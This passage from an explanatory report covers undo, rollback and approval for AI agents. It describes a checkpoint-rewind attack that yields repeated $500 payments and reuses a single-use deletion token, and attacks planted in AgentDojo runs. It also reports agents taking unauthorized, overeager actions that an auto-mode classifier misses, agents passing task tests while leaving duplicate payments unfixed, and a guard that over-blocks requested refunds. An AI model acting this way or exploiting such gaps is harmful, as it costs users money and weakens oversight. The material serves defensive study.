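None of these techniques can recall a courier who has already left. For actions that involve other companies, the usual method is the saga, which the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. A saga divides a long task into steps, T1, T2 and so on, and gives each step a compensating action, C1, C2 and so on. If the task fails after k steps, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

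T1, T2, …, Tk, then Ck, …, C2, C1

Suppose the mail-order company lets the assistant replace lost parcels. The assistant reserves a new item, books a courier and then emails the customer. The compensating actions are to release the item, cancel the courier for a small fee and send a correction. If the courier doesn't serve the customer's address, the harness only has to release the item, because no courier has been booked and no email has been sent.

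Compensating actions can fail too. If each works 95% of the time and a task needs three, all three work only about 86% of the time, so the harness has to retry the failures or pass them to a person. Other people can also see a half-finished task and act on it. A customer who finds the reserved item out of stock may buy elsewhere, and releasing the item doesn't bring that customer back. It therefore makes sense to put the hardest step to undo last. If the assistant sends its email only once the courier has accepted the booking, it will rarely need to send a correction.

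Sagas have since spread to AI agents. According to Waghmare and Sufi, Chang and Geng's SagaLLM (2025) combines compensation with persistent context for planning by several agents. Persistence matters because an agent that has lost track of the courier booking can't cancel it.

*Task-State Governance* introduced TaskVM in October 2026, a system that shows users its plan for undoing an agent's work. TaskVM keeps a log of the steps the agent has completed in ordinary applications. When the user asks to go back, it uses the log to show which steps it would restore and which effects it can't compensate for automatically. It locks anything irreversible and explains why. It then carries out the plan with clicks and keystrokes, as a person would. The plan can include only what is in the log, so if moving a meeting also triggered an automatic message to the guests, TaskVM could move the meeting back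 without accounting for the message.

The TaskVM benchmark used 36 tasks to compare TaskVM with two ordinary agents that operated the same applications. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the trials that required restoring an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded in 4 of 6, while the other agents succeeded in 0 of 3 and 0 of 5. This comparison favors TaskVM because neither of the other agents had a restore command. Overall, TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the simpler of the two other agents.

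In a separate study, 37 people used TaskVM and a chat interface to follow the same recorded runs. They felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted it more. Because the runs were recorded, the study measured how people felt about recovery, not how well it worked. Two of the six restorations failed, so greater trust could be a drawback if it leads users to take more risks.

### Why rewinding an agent doesn't rewind the world

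Many agent products save checkpoints, which are copies of the conversation and sometimes of local files, so that the user or the software can return to one after an error. Returning to a checkpoint restores the agent's own state but doesn't reverse its changes to outside services, which a company needs to be able to undo. It can even make things worse, because the agent loses its record of what it has already done.

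Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how this can lead to a repeated payment:

1. A user asks the agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a unique reference number, and the bank transfers the money.
2. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service sends back a faulty reply that crashes the agent.
3. The software restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer.
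4. The agent tries the transfer again and makes up a different reference number.
5. The bank sees a new number, treats the request as a new payment and sends another $500.

Banks use reference numbers to recognise repeated payment requests, but this only works if the program sends the same request each time. An ordinary program usually does, but a language model writes the request again each time and may change a detail. Bob can repeat the trick, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

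Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. They used one model and put the checkpoint at the most dangerous point, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. But users of all twelve agent frameworks they surveyed had complained about repeated or leftover effects, including emails sent twice. None of the twelve guarantees that a tool call takes effect only once.

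Rewinding an agent can also make a used approval work again. In another test, a manager gave an agent a single-use token to delete one customer's data, and the agent used it. An employee then rewound the agent to the moment after the approval and told it to delete a different customer's data. The attack succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every reuse.

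ACRFence, the proposed defence, keeps a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent. After a rewind, a second model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the agent gets the recorded reply and the action isn't repeated. If the call differs, for instance by naming another recipient, ACRFence blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues hadn't built or tested ACRFence when they published, and the second model could misjudge a call.

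A simpler remedy for refunds is for the harness to derive the reference number from the order. A repeated refund for order 4471 then always has the same number, so the payment provider can recognise it as a repeat. The drawback is that a person would have to supply a new number for a legitimate second refund on the same order.

Some newer systems save more than the conversation. AgentRewind, mentioned in *Safe to Resume?* (2026), saves both the agent's context and the environment it runs in. This restores files but still doesn't recover the $500. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines a rollback as a return to a checkpoint plus actions that compensate for what has already taken effect, where such actions exist. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) gives a machine-checked specification of what a framework should do when it resumes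 an agent, and offers a fix for the software that saves checkpoints.

Researchers have so far given rollback little attention. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memory and other state between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, while only 27, or about 6%, offered any kind of rollback. Some of those 27 only correct the agent's own memory or unwind a half-finished task, so fewer still can reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

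The 6% figure isn't the share of working agents whose actions can be undone, because the survey covers research rather than products and agents can use the undo features of Git or a hosting company. It does suggest that agent designers mostly leave undo to the systems around the agent. Benchmarks give them little reason to build it themselves. Ding and colleagues point out that AppWorld and τ-bench, two tests in which agents change simulated accounts and records, check whether an action was right but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

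## Turning reversibility into permission rules

The rule for granting a permission, V > p × L + C, counts the full loss L for every error. That overstates the expected loss when the company can usually repair the damage. For example, a wrongly deleted record is only a nuisance if the company has a copy. A better rule has to include how likely a repair is to work and what it costs.

### A loss that allows for recovery

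Let r be the chance that recovery works, K the cost of a recovery, and H the harm an error does before anyone notices it. The expected loss per action is then

expected loss = p × (r × K + (1 − r) × L + H)

Suppose that letting the office assistant delete a customer record saves $1 of an employee's time. One deletion in 2,000 hits the wrong record, and losing a record for good costs $10,000 (these figures are invented, and H is zero for now). With no way to restore records, the expected loss is $5 per deletion, so the assistant should not delete anything on its own. Now suppose the harness takes a snapshot first, which restores the record 95% of the time at a cost of $100:

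(0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $10,000) / 2,000 ≈ $0.30

Each deletion now gains the company about $0.70, less the cost of taking the snapshot. The answer depends heavily on how reliable the snapshots are:

| Chance that recovery works | Expected loss per deletion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.00 | loss of $4.00 |
| 50% | $2.53 | loss of $1.53 |
| 81% | $0.99 | about even |
| 95% | $0.30 | gain of $0.70 |
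| 99% | $0.10 | gain of $0.90 |

Most of the remaining $0.30 comes from the one recovery in 20 that fails. Raising the success rate from 95% to 99% would save 20 cents per deletion, while making recovery free would save only 5 cents. The company should therefore work on testing snapshots before it tries to make them cheaper to restore.

A rate of 95% is only plausible if something other than the agent does the restoring. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made by themselves in simulated environments, reset each situation to just after the mistake, and had twelve models continue from there. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, corrected the mistake in 21% of its runs without help and in 43% with repair instructions. None of the others corrected more than 3% without help. Telling the models that a mistake had occurred, or even where, made almost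 no difference for most of them.

At a recovery rate of 43%, the expected loss per deletion is still $2.87. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because 15 of the 129 mistakes were provably impossible to fix and nobody knows whether another 57 can be fixed. But even on mistakes with a known fix, the best model with instructions fully recovered only 54% of the time, where full recovery also meant finishing the task. Models can also finish a task without repairing the mistake. In one environment, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original mistake in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment.

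Dokme and colleagues also looked at when mistakes became impossible to correct. In all nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, it was when the mistaken action was taken. For mistakes like these, a check only helps if it comes before the action.

### What a company gives up by not waiting

An irreversible action has another cost, which is that the company can't use anything it learns afterwards. Economists call this quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in another paper of the same year, introduced the idea for decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, measures it by comparing the expected value of waiting with the better of the two choices available today:

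quasi-option value = E(wait) − max(E(act now), E(never act))

Suppose the assistant proposes to delete 5,000 old order records. Deleting them today saves the company $1,000, and deleting them in a month saves $900. There is a 10% chance that a dispute with the courier will go to court, in which case the records would be worth $6,000. The company will know by next month whether the dispute is going to court.

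- Delete today: $1,000.
- Keep the records for good: 0.1 × $6,000 = $600.
- Wait a month, then decide: 0.1 × $6,000 + 0.9 × $900 = $1,410.

Someone who compares only the first two options will delete the records. Waiting is worth $410 more, which is the quasi-option value. All of this advantage comes from learning about the dispute. If the company learned nothing new in the next month, waiting would be worth at most $900.

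*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the value of such information is never negative, because a company can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. But the harm from the delay can still exceed the value of the information.

If the company can restore deleted records for $100, it can delete them today instead of waiting, and restore them only if the dispute goes to court. The expected value of doing this is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $5,900 = $1,490. This is a good reason to let agents take reversible actions more freely, because the company gets the benefit at once and can still undo the action.

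Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone acted. But an office often learns only by acting. The company may not find out that a new email template confuses customers until some of them have read it, in which case the company would learn nothing by waiting a month. Sending the email to ten customers first would be better than either waiting or writing to everyone.

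Companies shouldn't expect too much precision from this approach. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. For most decisions about an agent's permissions, it is probably enough to ask whether waiting a day would give anyone more information.

### A default policy for the five classes

Waghmare and Sufi attach a default policy to each of their reversibility classes. The right-hand column applies it to the mail-order company.

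| Class | Default policy | What the office assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Act | Looks up order 4471 without asking |
| R1, restorable | Act, then notify | Deletes a record that the harness has copied, and tells the employee |
| R2, compensable | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Issues refunds it can still cancel, up to 300 euros a day |
| R3, hard to recover | Ask each time | Asks before deleting a record that only an administrator can restore |
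| R4, irreversible | Never act alone | Drafts an email for the employee to approve |

Under "never act alone", a person can still authorise the action. The policy also depends on whether the action can be undone at that moment. If the harness can't confirm that it has copied a record, the assistant has to ask before deleting the original.

A company could weaken the policy by labelling its tools as more reversible than they are. To guard against this, the software for running agents described in *L3M* (2026) bases each tool's tier on the effect that is hardest to undo. Developers can declare a tool less reversible than its effects imply, but not more, and the software won't start if a tool breaks this rule.

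The policy requires the office assistant to get approval for every email but lets it delete records that the harness has copied. The assistant writes 100 emails a day, so at 20 seconds each, an employee would spend about 33 minutes a day approving them. Once the harness had copied all 50,000 customer records, the assistant could delete them without asking. The deletion would be R1, but it could close the office until someone restored the database.

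### Searching for an undo before acting

Instead of relying on a fixed label, a system can look for a way to undo each action before allowing it. *POLAR* describes how this works:

1. A person writes down, for each tool that changes something, how other tools can reverse it. Each method gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal can score 1, a reversal that leaves some loss scores less, and an effect that uses something up or reaches outsiders scores 0.
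2. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR reads the current state from the database and the record of earlier calls.
3. It works backwards from the proposed change to find a sequence of steps that would undo it.
4. It gives the sequence the score of its weakest step, and blocks the change if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

Suppose the assistant plans to reserve a replacement item and book a courier. Releasing the item might score 1, and cancelling the courier for a small fee might score 0.9, so the sequence scores 0.9 and POLAR allows it. If the plan also includes an email to the customer, the score drops to 0. POLAR makes this decision without a language model, so the company can trace every refusal to a written rule. But POLAR never tests the undo steps, so they may fail in practice.

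The developers tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, using simulated customer-service tasks from three industries. The table shows four of the models' average task scores, from 0 to 1, without and with POLAR.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
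| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

Scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. The weaker models did better on airline tasks, while the stronger ones mostly did worse. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they reach outside parties, even though a customer may have asked for them. A company that used POLAR for the office assistant would have the same problem, because the assistant's main jobs are refunds and emails.

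It isn't clear that the search for an undo caused the gains. In one test on airline tasks, the developers let POLAR accept only exact reversals. Their airline rules contained no exact reversals, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, slightly more than the 0.080 gain with the full system. A weak model may do better on these tasks when it changes less. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and nobody checked how many of the 1,745 blocked actions would have done damage.

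### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how a reversibility rule would have performed by applying it to recordings of 1,046 agent runs from AgentDojo and 1,112 from τ²-bench. Of these runs, 1,209 had no attack and 949 contained instructions planted by an attacker. The attacker reached the goal in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

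They then counted how often each rule would have paused the agent for approval. The simplest alternative pauses at every action that writes something. Their session-aware rule follows the reversibility classes and becomes stricter about sending data out after the agent has read any.

| Rule | Attack actions paused (of 29) | Pauses in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
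| Pause at every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware, with web reading treated as harmless | 18 | 1,891 |
| Session-aware | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session-aware, with copies of some files | 29 | 1,903 |

The session-aware rule caught all 29 actions with nine more pauses, an increase of about 0.5%. The whole improvement comes from treating web reading as possible disclosure. All 11 additional cases were in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and when Waghmare and Sufi counted web pages as ordinary reading, the rule caught 18 actions, the same number as the simpler rule. The stricter treatment is reasonable, since attackers have smuggled data out through the addresses an agent opens. But these results don't show that sorting the other actions by reversibility protects better than asking before every write.

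The rule also didn't spare users many interruptions. It paused the harmless runs an average of about 1.6 times each, and only 119 of the 770 successful ones would have finished without a pause. Saving copies removed only one pause in total from the harmless runs, although Waghmare and Sufi simulated this only for additions to files. A company with many internal deletions could benefit more.

All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models fall for fewer of these attacks. The replay also can't show what would have happened after a pause. A pause stops an attack only if the person refuses the action, and even then the agent might have tried another route.

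### When reversibility gives the wrong answer

An action that is easy to reverse can still do severe harm before it is reversed. Suppose the assistant can take the online shop offline, and one in 2,000 of its actions closes the shop by mistake. Reopening it always works and costs $10, but the company loses $1,000 for every hour the shop is closed. If someone notices after six minutes, the expected loss per action is about 6 cents. If the mistake happens at night and nobody notices for 12 hours, the expected loss is about $6. Only H differs between the two cases. Waghmare and Sufi's policy would require the assistant to ask here because a special rule puts anything that affects a service's availability in R3, not because the action is hard to reverse.

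The deletion example has the same weakness. The snapshot made each deletion worth about $0.70, but that gain disappears if a wrong deletion does more than about $1,400 of harm before anyone notices. An alarm that alerts people to wrong deletions sooner can be worth as much as a better backup.

Many irreversible actions are trivial, though. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. A rule that stops every irreversible action would therefore stop nearly everything. The loss formula handles such actions better than the classes do. With no chance of recovery, the formula becomes p × L. A routine reply passes because its value of $0.50 exceeds its expected loss of $0.20, at least if the assistant can't reach other customers' data.

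Limiting what a tool can do can also make up for the lack of an undo. *L3M* puts even a tool whose effects can't be reversed in the second-safest tier if the permission limits every kind of effect the tool can have. The mail-order company could set such limits with an email tool that can write only to the address on the order and can't add attachments.

An action with a low average loss can still cause a rare disaster, such as the one email in a million sent with the wrong spreadsheet attached. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes that an agent relying on facts it stored earlier should proceed only if the action passes two tests. The first requires the expected loss to be below a limit and no greater than the cost of holding back. The second requires the chance of a loss above that same limit to be small. A company could set a much higher limit for the second test, such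 as $100,000, so that it screens only for disasters.

Waiting can have irreversible effects too. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. In an office, the assistant might notice at four o'clock that a parcel has the wrong address. The courier comes at five, and the employee who could approve the correction is out until six. If the assistant must always ask first, the parcel goes to the wrong house, and the log shows no error by the assistant.

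The downside of asking therefore includes whatever happens while the agent waits for an answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models a robot that can act on its own diagnosis of a fault or ask a person first. The person gives a correct answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If asking carries a penalty of 3 units, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. At a penalty of 6 the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask. In the parcel example, the company could let the assistant put a hold on the shipment, which keeps both options open until the employee returns.

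### Stopping halfway

A permission system can also cause a loss by blocking an action at the wrong moment. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to secure a rental flat. The agent pays a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. This is more than the user agreed to share, so a security monitor stops the process, as intended, and the user loses the deposit and the flat.

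A person in the same position could have negotiated with the agency, complained to a manager or decided to hand over the documents after all. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should offer the user that choice before it stops. The user would need a short summary of what the agent has completed, what it has undone, what is still pending and what can't be reversed. This seems right, but if an attacker is behind the demand, they can use the deposit to pressure the user, so the summary should include a warning that the request looks suspicious.

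They also propose that every permission with a real-world effect should include a remedy. Permission to book a courier would include permission to cancel the booking, and both would pass to another company's agent if it took over the task. Otherwise the second agent might be able to incur a cost but not reverse it. However, no remedy would have recovered the deposit, and the user may be asleep when the system needs a decision.

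A rule that checks one action at a time doesn't account for what earlier actions have committed the user to. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes the related point that the harm from a wrong irreversible step includes everything it sets in motion. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a coat for a larger size. The assistant cancels the original order, and the harness then blocks the new order because it costs more than the assistant is allowed to spend. By then someone else has bought the first coat, so the customer has neither. The harness could have prevented this by checking the permissions for both steps before allowing the cancellation.

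Bhatia and Neuman also worry that developers may put less effort into preventing mistakes that are easy to undo. This is a hypothesis they have not measured. In the deletion example, the expected loss with the snapshot was $0.30 at one error in 2,000. If the company relaxed its checks and errors rose to only one in 500, the expected loss would be $1.19 and the permission would no longer be worth granting. Bhatia and Neuman suggest counting every recovery against the agent's record, even when the recovery works perfectly.

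### What a rule needs besides reversibility

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should limit how far a company automates an action: how severe an error would be, whether anyone can reverse it, how soon someone must decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs. It calls reversibility the most important, because it "converts an error into a cost". An undo does do this, but the cost can still be too high.

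*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to compare rules that draw on different properties. A simulated agent carried out tasks of 20 actions each, and a controller with a fixed computing budget chose how to handle each action. It could let the action run, have it verified, try it in a sandbox if it was reversible, or ask a person if it was irreversible and serious.

| What the controller took into account | Tasks with a serious error (%) | Actions sent to a person (%) |
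|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 14.75 | 6.9 |
| Severity | 4.38 | 13.8 |
| Chance of failure × severity | 5.82 | 12.6 |
| The same, and the cost of each check (CASEL) | 7.02 | 8.7 |
| CASEL without reversibility | 15.53 | 0.0 |

Serious errors more than doubled when the controller ignored reversibility, but the simulation's assumptions explain much of this. Without reversibility, the controller could only verify actions, and Zhang, Shen and colleagues assumed that verification misses 42% of errors, while a sandbox misses 15% and a person misses 4%. The effect of severity is more informative because the first three controllers had the same checks and computing budget. Those that accounted for severity let through less than half as many serious errors as the one that accounted only for the chance of failure.

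For the mail-order company, each further variable has a place in the loss formula. The table fills them in for refunds.

| Variable | Where it enters | For the assistant's refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | L | About 60 euros per order |
| Scale | L, for the largest batch one misunderstanding could affect | 300 euros, the daily budget |
| Time to detection | H and r | An employee reads the list of refunds each evening |
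| Exposure to attackers | p | Strangers write the complaints |
| Cost of waiting | C | Customers wait longer for their money |
| Earlier steps in the task | L, and the cost of stopping | The assistant may already have sent a replacement |

These variables also affect one another. The assistant can cancel a refund within an hour of issuing it, so the refund counts as compensable and may draw on a budget. But if the employee reads the list only in the evening, nearly every mistaken refund will be more than an hour old. The chance of recovery is then close to zero, and the 300-euro limit is the company's only real protection. For cancellation to be useful, the company would have to review refunds every hour or hold them until the employee has read the list.

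## Who approves an action: people, written rules or a classifier

A company can use reversibility, severity and the other variables in the loss formula to decide which actions need approval, but approval only reduces losses if the approver refuses harmful actions. The company can have an employee answer a prompt for each action, write rules in advance, or leave the decision to a classifier, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

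### How people answer approval prompts

Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, which until recently asked its users before running most commands. They approve 97% of these prompts, according to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. They may still be reading the prompts carefully, because if only one in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of them. When Claude Code describes what it intends to do and asks for approval, users reject 39% of its plans. Some of those rejections are probably requests for a better plan rather than objections to a dangerous one, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people think harder about a whole plan than about a single command.

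Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts bypassed. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found similar rules among OpenAI staff who use Codex. For these users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is often no check.

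### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. In October 2026 the company announced that most of its Claude apps would soon also start in auto mode on several plans, so the mode's design now matters to people who don't write code as well.

A proposed action goes through up to six steps:

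1. Claude Code checks the rules that the user or company has written. As Anthropic explains, a rule can block the action or send it to a person before the classifier is involved.
2. Actions on a fixed list of safe tools, such as reading and searching files, run at once.
3. Changes to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them later in version control.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of helper agents. Its first stage gives a single yes or no, with an instruction to lean towards blocking.
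5. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage looks at the same information and reasons about it before deciding.
6. If the second stage also blocks the action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic designed it this way so that the agent can't talk it into approving something and planted instructions don't reach it. But if the agent proposes to cancel a job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or guessed it. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier everything, which made it worse at catching overeager actions. It caught the most when shown only the tool calls, but it then blocked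 things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given it a few more facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard uncommitted work.

Reversibility is only one of the criteria the classifier uses to block actions. The classifier has more than 20 default blocking rules. Some cover irreversible losses and data leaks, but others cover weakening a system's security, running code from unknown sources, and changing jobs that belong to someone else.

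Anthropic published its first results in March 2026:

| What Anthropic measured | First stage alone (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 calls by its own staff) | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Overeager actions let through (52 real cases) | 6.6 | 17 |
| Data leaks let through (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The second stage avoids about 810 wrongful blocks in 10,000 harmless calls, but it lets through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. If 0.4% of harmless calls are wrongly blocked, a session with 200 of them has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. That would be a serious nuisance if each block ended the session instead of making the agent try again.

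The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The classifier seems to be worse at judging whether a user has authorized an action than whether the action is dangerous.

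### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones.

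Anthropic reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They probably caught fewer because some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

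The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. But testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve things from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

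The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little reason to protect it. An engineer with access to a live database might be more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, and its danger was meant to be obvious, so the study doesn't measure how either approver handles borderline cases. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands each approver blocked during the study, and an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%. The vendor was also working for the company that sells the classifier.

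None of this seems enough to reverse the result. If real users stopped such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would stop about 41% of them, still less than half the classifier's rate. The size of the gap is much less certain, especially for people who get only a few prompts a day.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. From May to June 2026, the company looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

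These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions get flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions and six serious accidents, all flagged. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

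Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an August article on Anthropic's site, reports that several of the company's customers go back to manual review for their riskiest work. One, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works better.

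### An independent test with unclear requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found in April that auto mode let through 81.0% of unauthorized actions. This is the highest published miss rate for auto mode, compared with 17% in Anthropic's data. The rates differ mostly because the two evaluations tested and counted different things.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the system also contains a job with a nearly identical name that the agent must leave alone. The test deliberately placed similar items next to the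 right target throughout, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents from ordinary work. An approver often has to know who owns the items to tell them apart, but the classifier isn't given the results of the agent's lookups.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made or attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unauthorized:

| Changes counted | Unauthorized | Let through | False negatives (%) | False positives (%) |
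|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0 | 19.8 |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 91 | 64 | 70.3 | 31.9 |
| The 93 file edits that it didn't check | 51 | 51 | 100 | 0 |

The file edits were all inside the project, where auto mode allows them without a check by the classifier. Such edits are easy to review and undo in ordinary programming, but in this test the project files stood for jobs and stored data, so editing one could count as cancelling someone's job. Some real projects keep the settings of live systems in such files, but for many others the test overstates the risk.

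The unchecked edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. If auto mode had stopped all of them, it would still have let through 64 of the 142 unauthorized actions, or 45%. One task, deleting stored files, accounts for 78 of the misses, and without it the false negative rate falls to 64%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure with Anthropic's. The 81% is not an estimate for everyday use, but it is a good reason to be careful with vague requests, such as asking the office assistant to "sort out the late orders", when similar items belong to different people.

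The test also showed that a more cautious classifier isn't necessarily more accurate. The false negative rate was lower for work on high-impact systems than on low-impact ones (74.7% versus 88.1%), but auto mode also blocked a larger share of authorized actions (34.8% versus 9.2%). Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks, a difference of four tasks out of 128.

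Anthropic has changed the classifier since then. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real programming work and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Nobody has yet published a repeat of Ji and colleagues' test on the newer classifier. The improvement may be smaller on that test because its cases depend on ownership rather than malice.

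### Rules that users write

Written rules are appealing because a user can decide once, calmly, what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules in August with 113 people who don't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking an airport ride. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task and seven went beyond it.

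Yan compared three set-ups. One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The remaining 35 wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

People who wrote rules stopped the smallest share of actions that went beyond the task, 39.6%, compared with 53.9% for those with the model and 59.7% for those who approved everything by hand. The difference between written rules and manual approval remained statistically significant after correction, but the difference between written rules and the model did not.

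The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81.4%), and when prompted during the day, they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt. The table gives the approval rate when a prompt appeared.

| Action beyond the task | Approved everything by hand (%) | Model sent some to the user (%) | Wrote rules first (%) |
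|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3 | 50.0 | 61.3 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3 | 36.4 | 58.6 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3 | 40.9 | 65.2 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6 | 29.5 | 48.4 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4 | 38.6 | 61.3 |
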